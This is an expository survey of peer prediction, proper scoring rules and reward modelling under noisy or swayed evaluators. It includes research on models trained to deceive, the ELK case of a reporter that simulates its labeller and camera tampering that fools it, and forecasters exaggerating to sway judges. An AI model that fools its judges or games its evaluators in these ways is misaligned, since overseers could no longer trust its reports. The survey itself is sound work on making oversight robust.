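Hugo's calculation assumes that Iris is honest. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who departs from it alone expects to lose. Other equilibria can also exist.

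If everyone says "high" regardless of their impression, each person's forecast gives 68% to "high", which is certain to be reported. Everyone then scores log 0.68, about −0.386, which is more than honest people score. Someone who says "low" instead scores −1.139. The group therefore has a reason to agree on "high" beforehand, and nobody has a reason to break the agreement, even though the reports then contain no information.

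Miller and colleagues suggest picking the reference raters at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for pairs to collude. This doesn't help when every rater gives the same report. They also show how to make payments add up to zero by having each rater fund someone else's payment. The group as a whole then can't profit from collusion, but saying "high" every time is still an equilibrium.

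Another approach is to subtract a penalty from each person's score that depends only on other people's reports. Suppose ten people rate a restaurant, and each loses 0.5 if the other nine all agree. Nobody can affect their own penalty, so honesty is still each person's best choice when the others are honest. Nine honest diners all agree only 13% of the time, so if everyone is honest, each person's expected score after the penalty is about −0.694. If everyone always says "high", the penalty always applies and each person gets −0.886.

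*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that, for yes-or-no impressions, the organiser can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the payments. The organiser must know how common each impression is and how strongly people's impressions are related. The method can't work if "high" and "low" are perfectly symmetric, as in Hugo's case, because a group that swaps the two words produces reports with the same pattern as honest ones.

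### Why agreed relabelling is hard to punish

An organiser often doesn't know how common each impression is. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, show that in this case no payment scheme can guarantee that honesty pays strictly more than an agreed relabelling, such as everyone saying "low" for "high" and "high" for "low". This holds for any scheme that calculates payments from the reports alone, even if people also report forecasts.

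The proof compares situations that look identical to the organiser. Suppose 70% of diners in Ashford have good meals, 30% in Barton do, and the towns are otherwise mirror images. If diners in Ashford swap "good" and "bad", their reports look exactly like honest reports from Barton, so they must earn the same. Likewise, swapped reports from Barton must earn the same as honest reports from Ashford. Now suppose honest reports paid strictly more than swapped ones in both towns. Honest reports from Ashford would then earn more than swapped reports from Ashford, and so more than honest reports from Barton. By the same argument, honest reports from Barton would earn more than honest reports from Ashford, which is a contradiction.

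Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism comes close to this limit. It pays individuals for agreeing with others but pays the group for disagreement. People who coordinate their reports tend to agree too much, which lowers the group's total. Honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except relabelling, which pays the same. Relabelling requires every participant to adopt the same code, and restaurant reviewers, for example, would gain nothing by doing so.

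### Asking people to predict other people's answers

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) asks every respondent for their own answer and a forecast of how often others will give each answer, which removes the need to know how common each impression is. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted, and it also rewards accurate forecasts.

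This favours honest answers even from people who think they are in the minority. In the product example, someone with a bad experience expects 46% of the others to have had one too. Those others will also forecast 46%, but people with good experiences will forecast only 29%, so the respondent expects an average forecast of about 37%. Since 46% is higher than 37%, the respondent expects "bad" to be more common than predicted and "good" to be less common, which makes "bad" the better answer.

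The original analysis assumes an unlimited number of respondents. According to Kong and Schoenebeck, it shows that respondents score at least as high in the honest equilibrium as in any other, but not that they score higher. Later versions work with small groups, though respondents must still make forecasts as well as answer the question.

### Comparing answers across tasks

If people answer several similar questions, the organiser doesn't need the forecasts. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) credits Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) with the first such method. Their method rewards two people for giving the same answer to the same question, then subtracts the rate at which their answers to different questions match. In the restaurant example, honest diners agree about the same restaurant with probability 0.68 and about different restaurants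 with probability 0.5, so the expected score is 0.18. If everyone always says "high", both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0.

Peer loss uses a similar subtraction to train classifiers. For yes-or-no tasks with independent errors, the expected score is

2m(1 − m)J₁J₂,

where m is the share of tasks whose true answer is yes, and J₁ and J₂ are Youden's index for the two people's reports. With m = 0.5 and both indices at 0.6, this gives 0.18 again. If Hugo guesses on half the tasks, his J halves and so does his score.

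A later method, correlated agreement, extends this to questions with more than two answers. Requiring exact matches may then be too strict, because one person's four stars may correspond to another's five. The method therefore rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. The organiser has to know these pairs or estimate them from the data. If they are estimated from a finite number of tasks, the guarantee is only approximate.

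Kong's determinant mechanism needs no such estimate. It splits the tasks into two batches and makes a table for each batch, counting how often two people gave each pair of answers. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. With yes-or-no questions and two tasks per batch, a table's determinant is +1 if the two people agree on both tasks and each person uses both answers, −1 if they disagree on both tasks and each person uses both answers, and 0 otherwise. Someone who always says "high" therefore always gets 0.

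For honest diners, each batch has an expected score of 0.18, so the expected payment is 0.18², or about 0.032. Kong proves that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy earns more on average, whatever other people do. If at least one other person's reports are informative, every strategy except relabelling earns strictly less than honesty. The guarantee needs only two people and twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, so four tasks for yes-or-no questions and ten for a five-star scale. Kong describes the mechanism as the first to offer this guarantee with a finite number of tasks and no prior knowledge.

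The tasks must be independent and look alike in advance, and each person must use the same strategy on all of them. The incentive is also weak with only four tasks. An honest pair gets +1 about 5.6% of the time, −1 about 2.4% of the time and 0 otherwise, so someone could take part many times before noticing that honesty raises their average score.

### Information that peers share for other reasons

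These payments reward accuracy only if the truth is the sole link between people's reports. This is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose half of all restaurants have a red door, which every diner notices but which is unrelated to the food. Diners could all report "high" for red doors and "low" for the rest. The table compares expected payments in the running example.

| What people do | Log payment | Same-task minus different-task agreement | Determinant mechanism, four tasks |
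|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Hugo alone swaps his answers | −0.898 | −0.18 | 0.032 |
| Everyone says "high" | −0.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone swaps their answers | −0.627 | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| Everyone reports the door | −0.386 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The methods that compare tasks solve the problem of everyone saying "high", but they pay people far more for reporting the door than for reporting the food. Kong's dominance guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it only covers strategies that use the impression people received, not other information.

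A well-informed person can also have an incentive to lie when everyone else is honest. Suppose an expert knows that a popular belief is false but expects 70% of other people to endorse it. With the log payments above, the expert would expect to earn about −0.61 by endorsing it and −0.91 by telling the truth. Miller and colleagues compare the expert to a "Yes Man", an employee who says what the boss is likely to think. They suggest asking for separate ratings of, for example, food, décor and service, so that people have no unreported information that helps predict another person's answers.

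Many crowd workers can now easily get shared answers by asking the same language model. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) scores workers using other workers' reports and sample answers from a language model, aiming to give those who report their own judgement a higher score than those who copy the model. The restaurant example shows why this kind of extra information helps. If the organiser knew the door colours and compared only restaurants with the same door colour, people who reported the colour would always agree, whether they were reporting on the same restaurant or different ones, so their score would fall from 0.50 to 0.

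Like human labellers, language models can make the same mistakes independently. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of language models that check factual claims without access to sources. It then checks the panels' riskiest approvals against sources.

### A test with people

Kong and colleagues describe an experiment that Gao and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for money. Some participants received peer-prediction payments, calculated with full knowledge of how the impressions were distributed, and others received a flat fee. Those who received the flat fee reported truthfully more often.

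The result is evidence against using peer prediction to make people honest when honesty takes no extra effort. But participants only had to repeat a signal they had been given, so the experiment couldn't show whether the payments make people work harder. Participants also saw only the payoffs, and nobody told them that honesty was an equilibrium. An organiser would normally explain this, and the explanation might change the result. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people paid by an ordinary proper scoring rule learned, with training and feedback, that honesty was their best strategy.

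### Training language models with peer prediction

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models' written answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, with and without seeing another's. The score for answer A, when it helps to predict answer B, is

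log P(B given A) − log P(B).

An answer scores well if it makes other participants' answers easier to predict. The expert that makes these predictions can be much smaller than the participants because it doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score, without using the correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, wrote the answers to questions on 85 subjects, and the expert had only 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

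This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the participants were honest, and the model was trained on a fixed set of scored answers, so training could not reward new answers that fooled the expert.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the scores identify correct answers. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness when the same models act as peer-prediction experts or as ordinary judges that rate each answer directly.

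| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct judgement with small models and worse with large ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that a weak expert has to rely on the answer it sees, so a misleading answer hurts its predictions more and earns a lower score. A capable expert can work out much of the answer alone. That could explain why the correlation shrinks as the expert grows, but not why it becomes negative. They recommend choosing an expert by testing candidates on a few questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some record of the truth.

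Widespread deception is another weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. Results were better with a 360-million-parameter expert, but mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive. Performance also depended on the subject. Across topics, the correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where shared misconceptions might be common.

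### Asking whether two answers have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model the simpler question of whether two responses could come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is Youden's index for the model's answers. Distorting a response tends to make its source harder to recognise.

They tested this on ten datasets of translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers. For each dataset, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to respond in about 30 ways, some faithful to the source and others distorted or lazy. The same-source scores separated the good responses from the bad ones by more than half a standard deviation, the target set in advance, on all ten datasets. When the same model judged quality directly with access to the source, it reached the target on nine datasets. Without the source, it reached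 the target on four and preferred the bad responses on three others.

Scores from the same-source question were also harder to manipulate with superficial changes such as altered capitals or inserted codes. In Robertson and Koyejo's test on summaries of Reddit posts, a pair of faithful summaries scored higher than a pair with one bad summary 77% of the time before the changes and 71% to 76% of the time after them. But all four changes raised the average score, so meaningless patterns can still increase a report's score.

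The score measures shared information, not accuracy or usefulness. On news articles, summaries rewritten as conspiracy theories scored 0.62, almost as high as the human-written summaries at 0.64. On scientific papers, lazy machine-written reviews scored 0.89, higher than the human reviewers' 0.82. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test models trained to maximise the score, and they note that such a model might fill its answers with details from the source whether or not they were useful.

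### Using repeated runs instead of peers

A language model can answer the same question many times, so an evaluator might compare its answers with each other. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that agreement between two runs understates how much the answers depend on the question. Suppose each question has a hidden yes-or-no property, and a model identifies it correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Measured with natural logarithms, the model's answer contains 0.193 units of information about the property, but only 0.066 units about a second run's answer.

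Robertson proposes a way to measure the larger quantity. The evaluator takes one answer and counts how many more runs it takes to get that answer again, once using the same question and once using fresh questions. The first count tends to be lower if the answer is specific to the question. A payment based on the two counts equals, in expectation, the information the answer contains about the question. The number of runs has no upper limit, and the work is purely theoretical so far.

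Separate runs can meet the independence requirement by design, because each one starts afresh from the same question. But an answer can carry information about the question without being correct, so a model that makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain kind of question can score as high as one that gets those questions right.

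## What if the evaluator's errors depend on the case or on the report?

The corrections described so far use the same error rates, a and b, for every case. They can fail if some cases are harder to judge than others. They can also fail if the evaluator reads the forecast and believes it, because the forecaster can then influence the label.

### When some cases are harder to judge

If the error rates vary, the best report on each case is the probability that the evaluator will say yes to that case. Suppose half the cases are easy, with both error rates at 5%, and half are hard, with both at 35%. If events are equally common in the two groups, an audit of all the cases will find that both rates average 20%. The table shows the best reports with no correction and with a correction based on that average.

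| Cases | Belief | Best report, no correction | Best report, corrected for 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Hard | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hard | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The correction is too large for easy cases, where it makes the reports worse than they were without it, and too small for hard ones. For a belief of 0.7, the two corrected reports average exactly 0.7, so someone who checked only the average would miss both errors.

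The errors also change the order of the cases, which random errors don't do when J is positive. An easy case with a probability of 0.7 gets a higher report than a hard case with a probability of 0.9, with or without the correction. A doctor who used these reports to decide which patients to see first would see some in the wrong order.

If the evaluator can tell which cases are hard, estimating a and b separately for each group solves the problem, but often nobody can tell. Toner and Storkey suggest that labellers may make fewer mistakes on clear cases and more when the possible answers are almost equally likely. They extend forward correction to such errors by replacing a + Jr with any function that gives each report a different value. Their extension works if the error rate depends only on the event's probability, but not in the example above, where cases with the same probability have different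 error rates.

### A model that predicts its judge

A model trained on human labels may learn to predict what people will say, even when they are wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by labelling videos.

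The reporter could learn to express in words what the system has worked out, which Christiano and colleagues call direct translation. It could instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video, which they call human simulation. The two methods give different answers when something fools the person, such as a thief tampering with the camera.

Suppose tampering fools the labeller in 1% of the training cases, so the labeller marks the diamond as present when it isn't. A direct translator that gives the diamond a 1% chance of being there has a logarithmic loss of 4.6 on each of these cases. A human simulator that gives it a 99% chance has a loss of 0.01. The mistakes add about 0.046 to the translator's average loss compared with the simulator's, which favours the simulator in training.

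The worry remains even if people make no labelling mistakes. If they label only cases they understand, the two kinds of reporter can have exactly the same loss. The scoring rule then favours neither, but the two may give different answers later, on cases that people don't understand.

An obvious response is to use better-informed labels. A person who planned the tampering can label the case correctly even if the video would fool everyone else. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer then has a loss of 4.6, and the translator has a loss of 0.01. AI assistants could also help people understand more of what is happening.

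But a reporter can also learn to simulate the better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that tampers with the camera by exploiting physics that neither people nor their assistants understand. They argue that teaching people everything the system has learned might take far more computation than training the system did.

Changing the training objective may not solve this either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example with the system's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible.

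These arguments are based on finding any plausible situation in which a method fails. They show that labels made with better information don't guarantee honest answers, but they don't show how often real models learn to predict their judges. Better labels still help in every case where they correct a mistake.

### When the report sways the evaluator

Now suppose the evaluator checks the facts and records the truth with probability 1 − k. Otherwise the evaluator trusts the forecaster and says yes with probability r, the reported probability. The chance of a yes label is

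Q = (1 − k)p + kr.

The forecaster can't simply report the probability of a yes label, because changing the report changes that probability. The expected Brier loss is

r² − 2rQ + Q = (1 − 2k)r² − [2(1 − k)p − k]r + (1 − k)p.

If k is below 1/2, this is a U-shaped curve in r. Its slope is zero at

r = [2(1 − k)p − k]/(2 − 4k).

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1, respectively. With k = 0.2, someone whose belief is 0.7 should report about 0.767. For a belief of 0.9, the formula gives 1.03, so the best report is 1.

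| k | Best report for a belief of 0.7 | Best report for a belief of 0.9 | Lowest belief for which the best report is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.944 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.786 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |

Exaggeration can reduce the expected loss, which is (r − Q)² + Q(1 − Q). The second term, the loss from uncertainty, doesn't normally depend on the report, but here an exaggerated report lowers it by making the label more predictable. The gain is small. With k = 0.2 and a belief of 0.7, the expected loss falls from 0.210 for an honest report to 0.207 for the best one.

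At k = 1/2 the expected-loss curve becomes a straight line, and above 1/2 it bends the other way, so the lowest point is at one end. The expected loss is (1 − k)(1 − p) for a report of 1 and (1 − k)p for a report of 0. The best report is therefore 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any below it, as with absolute error. The labels can hide this exaggeration. If k is 0.8 and the forecaster reports 1 for events with a probability of 0.6, those events get a yes label 92% of the time.

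The logarithmic loss discourages complete certainty, because an evaluator who sometimes checks the facts can still record the opposite of the report. But with k = 0.2, the best reports for beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9 are still too high, at about 0.75 and 0.94. Chan (2022) uses the same formula for Q in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and proves that no strictly proper rule makes honesty optimal unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

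Random errors can partly hide the exaggeration. Suppose the evaluator's checks have the usual error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, and k is again 0.2. For a belief of 0.9, the random errors alone would make 0.73 the best report, and the evaluator's trust raises the best report to about 0.81. An evaluator who saw that report might think underconfidence was the only problem.

### Forecasts that influence events

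The same mathematics applies to performative prediction, where a forecast influences the event itself. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability of a bank run. Readers respond by withdrawing their money or leaving it in the bank. In this example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once readers had reacted.

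They call such a forecast a fixed point, and count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it. They prove that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no events under the Brier loss, the best report can differ from the resulting probability by as much as k/2, where k now measures how strongly the forecast affects the event. With k = 0.2, the maximum difference is 10 percentage points.

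Special scoring rules can make the gap as small as desired for yes-or-no events, but they require impractically uneven stakes. For example, with k = 0.2, an exponential rule can reduce the gap to one percentage point, but a small misreport then lowers the expected score about 22,000 times as much near 0.75 as near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that differ exponentially, and that no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

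The incentive to exaggerate disappears if the forecaster ignores its own influence on the labels. Suppose k is 0.2 and a model initially reports 0.9 for events with a probability of 0.7. The evaluator says yes to 74% of them. If engineers repeatedly retrain the model on the latest labels and collect new ones, its reports go from 0.9 to 0.74, then 0.708, and approach 0.7. A training method that searches for the reports with the best scores and lets the evaluator respond to each one would find 0.767.

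A forecast that causes a bank run changes the outcome itself, so the record is still correct, whereas a forecast that sways an evaluator changes only the record. If the evaluator also makes random errors, a fixed point is an accurate forecast of the label, not of the truth.

### Do judges favour confident answers?

Several experiments have found that people and language models trust confident answers more. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write in an assertive or an uncertain style. They asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors and checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors than the researchers did, and the difference was largest for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer errors in uncertain answers than in ordinary ones, while the crowdworkers marked more.

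The crowdworkers' ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. As Hosking and colleagues note, this doesn't show which causes the other, since good answers may sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own error counts is better evidence, although they aren't perfectly neutral judges.

Paying attention to confidence can improve a judge's assessments when the confidence is informative, though it still gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people assessed an AI system's moves in a puzzle task, and hedged messages made them less likely to think a move was correct. When the researchers used the right answers to place the hedges, people became better at telling right moves from wrong ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty didn't have the same benefit.

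In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models acting as judges by rewriting pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded assertive and the better one didn't. The table shows how often the rewriting changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.3% |
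| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 68.4% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of tone on the stronger judges, because any rewriting can change some verdicts. Across all 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude-3.7-Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right.

Newer models are often hard to fool with tone alone. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired assertive wrong answers with hedged correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. A warning about the bias raised the last two scores to about 96%. The test did not include a comparison with neutral wording, so tone may not have caused all the mistakes. Fake citations reduced accuracy much more, to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and 51.0% for Gemma.

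More assertive wording doesn't always help. In the instruction-following tests of *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), model judges preferred neutral wording to both hedged and strengthened wording. But *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models are biased towards confident answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting reward models' preference for long answers could increase the pressure to sound confident.

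These experiments varied wording, not stated probabilities, so they don't provide an estimate of k. But they show that assuming k = 0 is unsafe for many judges who can see the report.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy for an evaluator who is swayed by the report is to hide it. If a person decides whether it rained without seeing the forecast, k is zero. The remaining errors may vary from case to case, but the forecaster can't influence them. Hiding the report is harder when the evaluator has to judge a written answer. An organiser can remove the stated probability and rewrite the answer in a neutral tone, but can't remove the argument.

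If the evaluators must see the report, independent labels can help. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose a score for forecasts that influence events, using several outcomes that occur under the same forecast. With two outcomes, y₁ and y₂, their Brier version simplifies to

(r − y₁)(r − y₂).

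The same formula works for labels from two swayed evaluators. If the truth is t, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, each label is on average (1 − k)t + kr. The average of r minus a label is therefore (1 − k)(r − t). If the two evaluators' errors are independent given the truth and the report, the average of the product is

(1 − k)²(r − t)².

This is the Brier loss against the truth multiplied by a constant, so honest reporting is optimal again for any k below 1, and the organiser doesn't need to know k. For a report of 0.9, the loss is 0.01 if both evaluators say yes, 0.81 if both say no and −0.09 if they disagree.

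The method fails if the same reports persuade both evaluators. In the extreme case, the evaluators always give the same label, and the formula becomes the ordinary Brier loss, which doesn't remove the effect of random errors either.

Case-by-case audits can deal with both kinds of dependence. If an auditor checks a random half of the cases and corrects their labels, k falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the best report for a belief of 0.9 falls from 1 to 0.95. In Chan's model, heavier audit penalties also reduce exaggeration but don't eliminate it. To eliminate it, Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed amount, so that only the audits provide an incentive. However, the penalty in that model depends on the true probability, which an auditor rarely knows.

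An organiser can get the same benefit by scoring only the audited cases against the truth with a strictly proper rule. This makes honesty optimal however the evaluator's errors arise, as long as forecasters don't know in advance which cases the auditor will check. Its drawback is that the other labels go to waste. To use them, the organiser can score every case against its label and, if the auditor checks a share s of the cases at random, add

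[S(r, truth) − S(r, label)]/s

to the score of each audited case. On average, this replaces the label with the truth, even if the error rates vary with the case or the report.

Individual scores can be extreme when audits are rare. Suppose the auditor checks 10% of cases, and a forecaster reports 0.9 on a case that the evaluator wrongly labels yes. The forecaster gets a Brier loss of 0.01, plus 8 if the auditor checks that case. The auditor also must not see the report, or the forecaster may be able to influence the audit too.

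## What does a reward model learn from mistaken human judgements?

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give either one a score, so developers often collect choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model gives each answer a number, its reward. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the chance p that a person chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

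p = 1/(1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)).

If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2.94, they choose A 95% of the time. Only the gaps between rewards matter, because adding the same number to every reward leaves these percentages unchanged (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

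Training minimises the logarithmic loss of p against the recorded choices, so a reward model forecasts human choices. Because the logarithmic loss is strictly proper, the best forecast is the frequency with which labellers choose A, including the times they choose it by mistake.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

Suppose labellers make random mistakes that reverse a choice with probability ε, whichever answer is better. Both error rates are then ε, J is 1 − 2ε, and the labels favour A with probability

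q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

With 20% flips, the model learns a true preference of 95% as 77%, and the reward gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21.

| True gap | True preference | Learned preference | Learned gap | Share of gap kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 | 59% |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 | 49% |
| 2.94 | 95% | 77% | 1.21 | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 1.36 | 27% |

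The learned gap can't exceed 1.39, however large the true gap is. But the better answer still gets the higher reward, because q is above one half exactly when p is. This ordering is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

The learned order is less reliable for answers that people never compare directly. Suppose A is truly 5 points above B, C is 2 above D, and D is 2 above B, and people compare only those three pairs. A is then truly one point above C. If 20% of judgements are flipped, the model learns that A is 1.36 above B. It also learns that C is about 0.99 above D and D is about 0.99 above B, which puts C about 1.97 above B, so it ranks C above A.

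The sizes of the gaps also matter when a developer averages rewards over prompts. Suppose a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one by 5 on one prompt in five and worse by 1 on the other four. Its true average reward is 0.2 higher than the old version's, but the average computed from the learned gaps is 0.18 lower.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the reward differences. Developers usually maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, a penalty for changing the model too much. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose β is 1, the starting model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and a good one the rest of the time, and the good answer's true reward is 5 points higher.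 Training cuts the harmful answer to 0.07% with the true rewards, but only to 2.8% with the learned rewards.

Lowering β to 0.27 would restore the full effect of the 5-point gap, but it would also double the effect of a 1-point gap. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates mistakes that avoid this problem. The labellers' chance of choosing correctly rises with the reward gap along the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so their mistakes are concentrated on close calls. These mistakes multiply every gap by the same constant, so a change in β can compensate exactly.

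### How often labellers disagree

Annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement of 0.27 and 0.39 for two datasets of human choices, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), annotators compared 209 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Trained in-house annotators matched GPT-4's judgement 64% of the time, and annotators hired from the public matched it 44%.

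People also contradict themselves. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical annotator's scores in the PRISM dataset differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran software on five public datasets that flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each as suspicious. These figures are hard to turn into a flip rate because the software flags labels that contradict a model's predictions, so a high figure may only mean that the choices are hard to predict.

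Labellers can also disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose two labellers agree on 68% of pairs. This could happen because everyone prefers the same answer but each labeller makes a mistake 20% of the time, or because 20% of people prefer the other answer. The labels look the same in both cases, so the model learns a reward gap of 1.39 either way. Correcting for flipped labels is right in the first case but would erase a real minority preference in the second. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly argues that disagreement can reflect ambiguous prompts and differing values.

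### Shared leanings change the order

Random labelling errors are an easier problem than the biases labellers can share, because random errors still leave the better answer in each pair preferred on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common faults in preference data, and the previous section described judges who favour assertive answers.

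Suppose a short answer is better by 1 point, but labellers choose as if length added 1.5 points to the longer one. They pick the short answer only 38% of the time, and the model learns that the long one is better by 0.5. Collecting more labels makes this wrong estimate more precise. Correcting for random flips increases the error, because the correction widens every estimated gap. A developer who assumed that 10% of labels were flipped would estimate that the long answer is better by 0.63.

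### Correcting the loss for random flips

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. The loss is the same as a reward model's, so random flips in people's choices shrink the gaps between rewards here too.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the backward correction to this loss. With L₁ as the loss for the recorded choice and L₂ as the loss for the opposite one, the earlier formula becomes

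[(1 − ε)L₁ − εL₂]/(1 − 2ε).

They estimate that training then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are. The same formula works for a separate reward model.

Engineers had already tried a simpler remedy, label smoothing, which uses (1 − ε)L₁ + εL₂. Because of the plus sign, it shrinks the gaps a second time. With 20% of labels flipped and ε set to 0.2, the flips reduce a gap of 2.94 to 1.21, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.67. Smoothing can still help by discouraging a model from memorising individual labels.

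Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on a model that writes film reviews, after flipping 40% of the choices at random. They used a separate classifier's score for positive sentiment as the true reward.

| Training method | Clean labels | No correction | Label smoothing | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Separate reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

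Backward correction did less well in a later test on general prompts. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 comparisons. The table shows how often another reward model scored its answers above those of a model trained by ordinary DPO without added flips, so 50% means the two were equally good. Label smoothing and backward correction used the true flip rate.

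| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Backward correction | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

One possible reason for the weaker result is the unlimited reward for memorising labels, described earlier, which applies to flipped pairs too.

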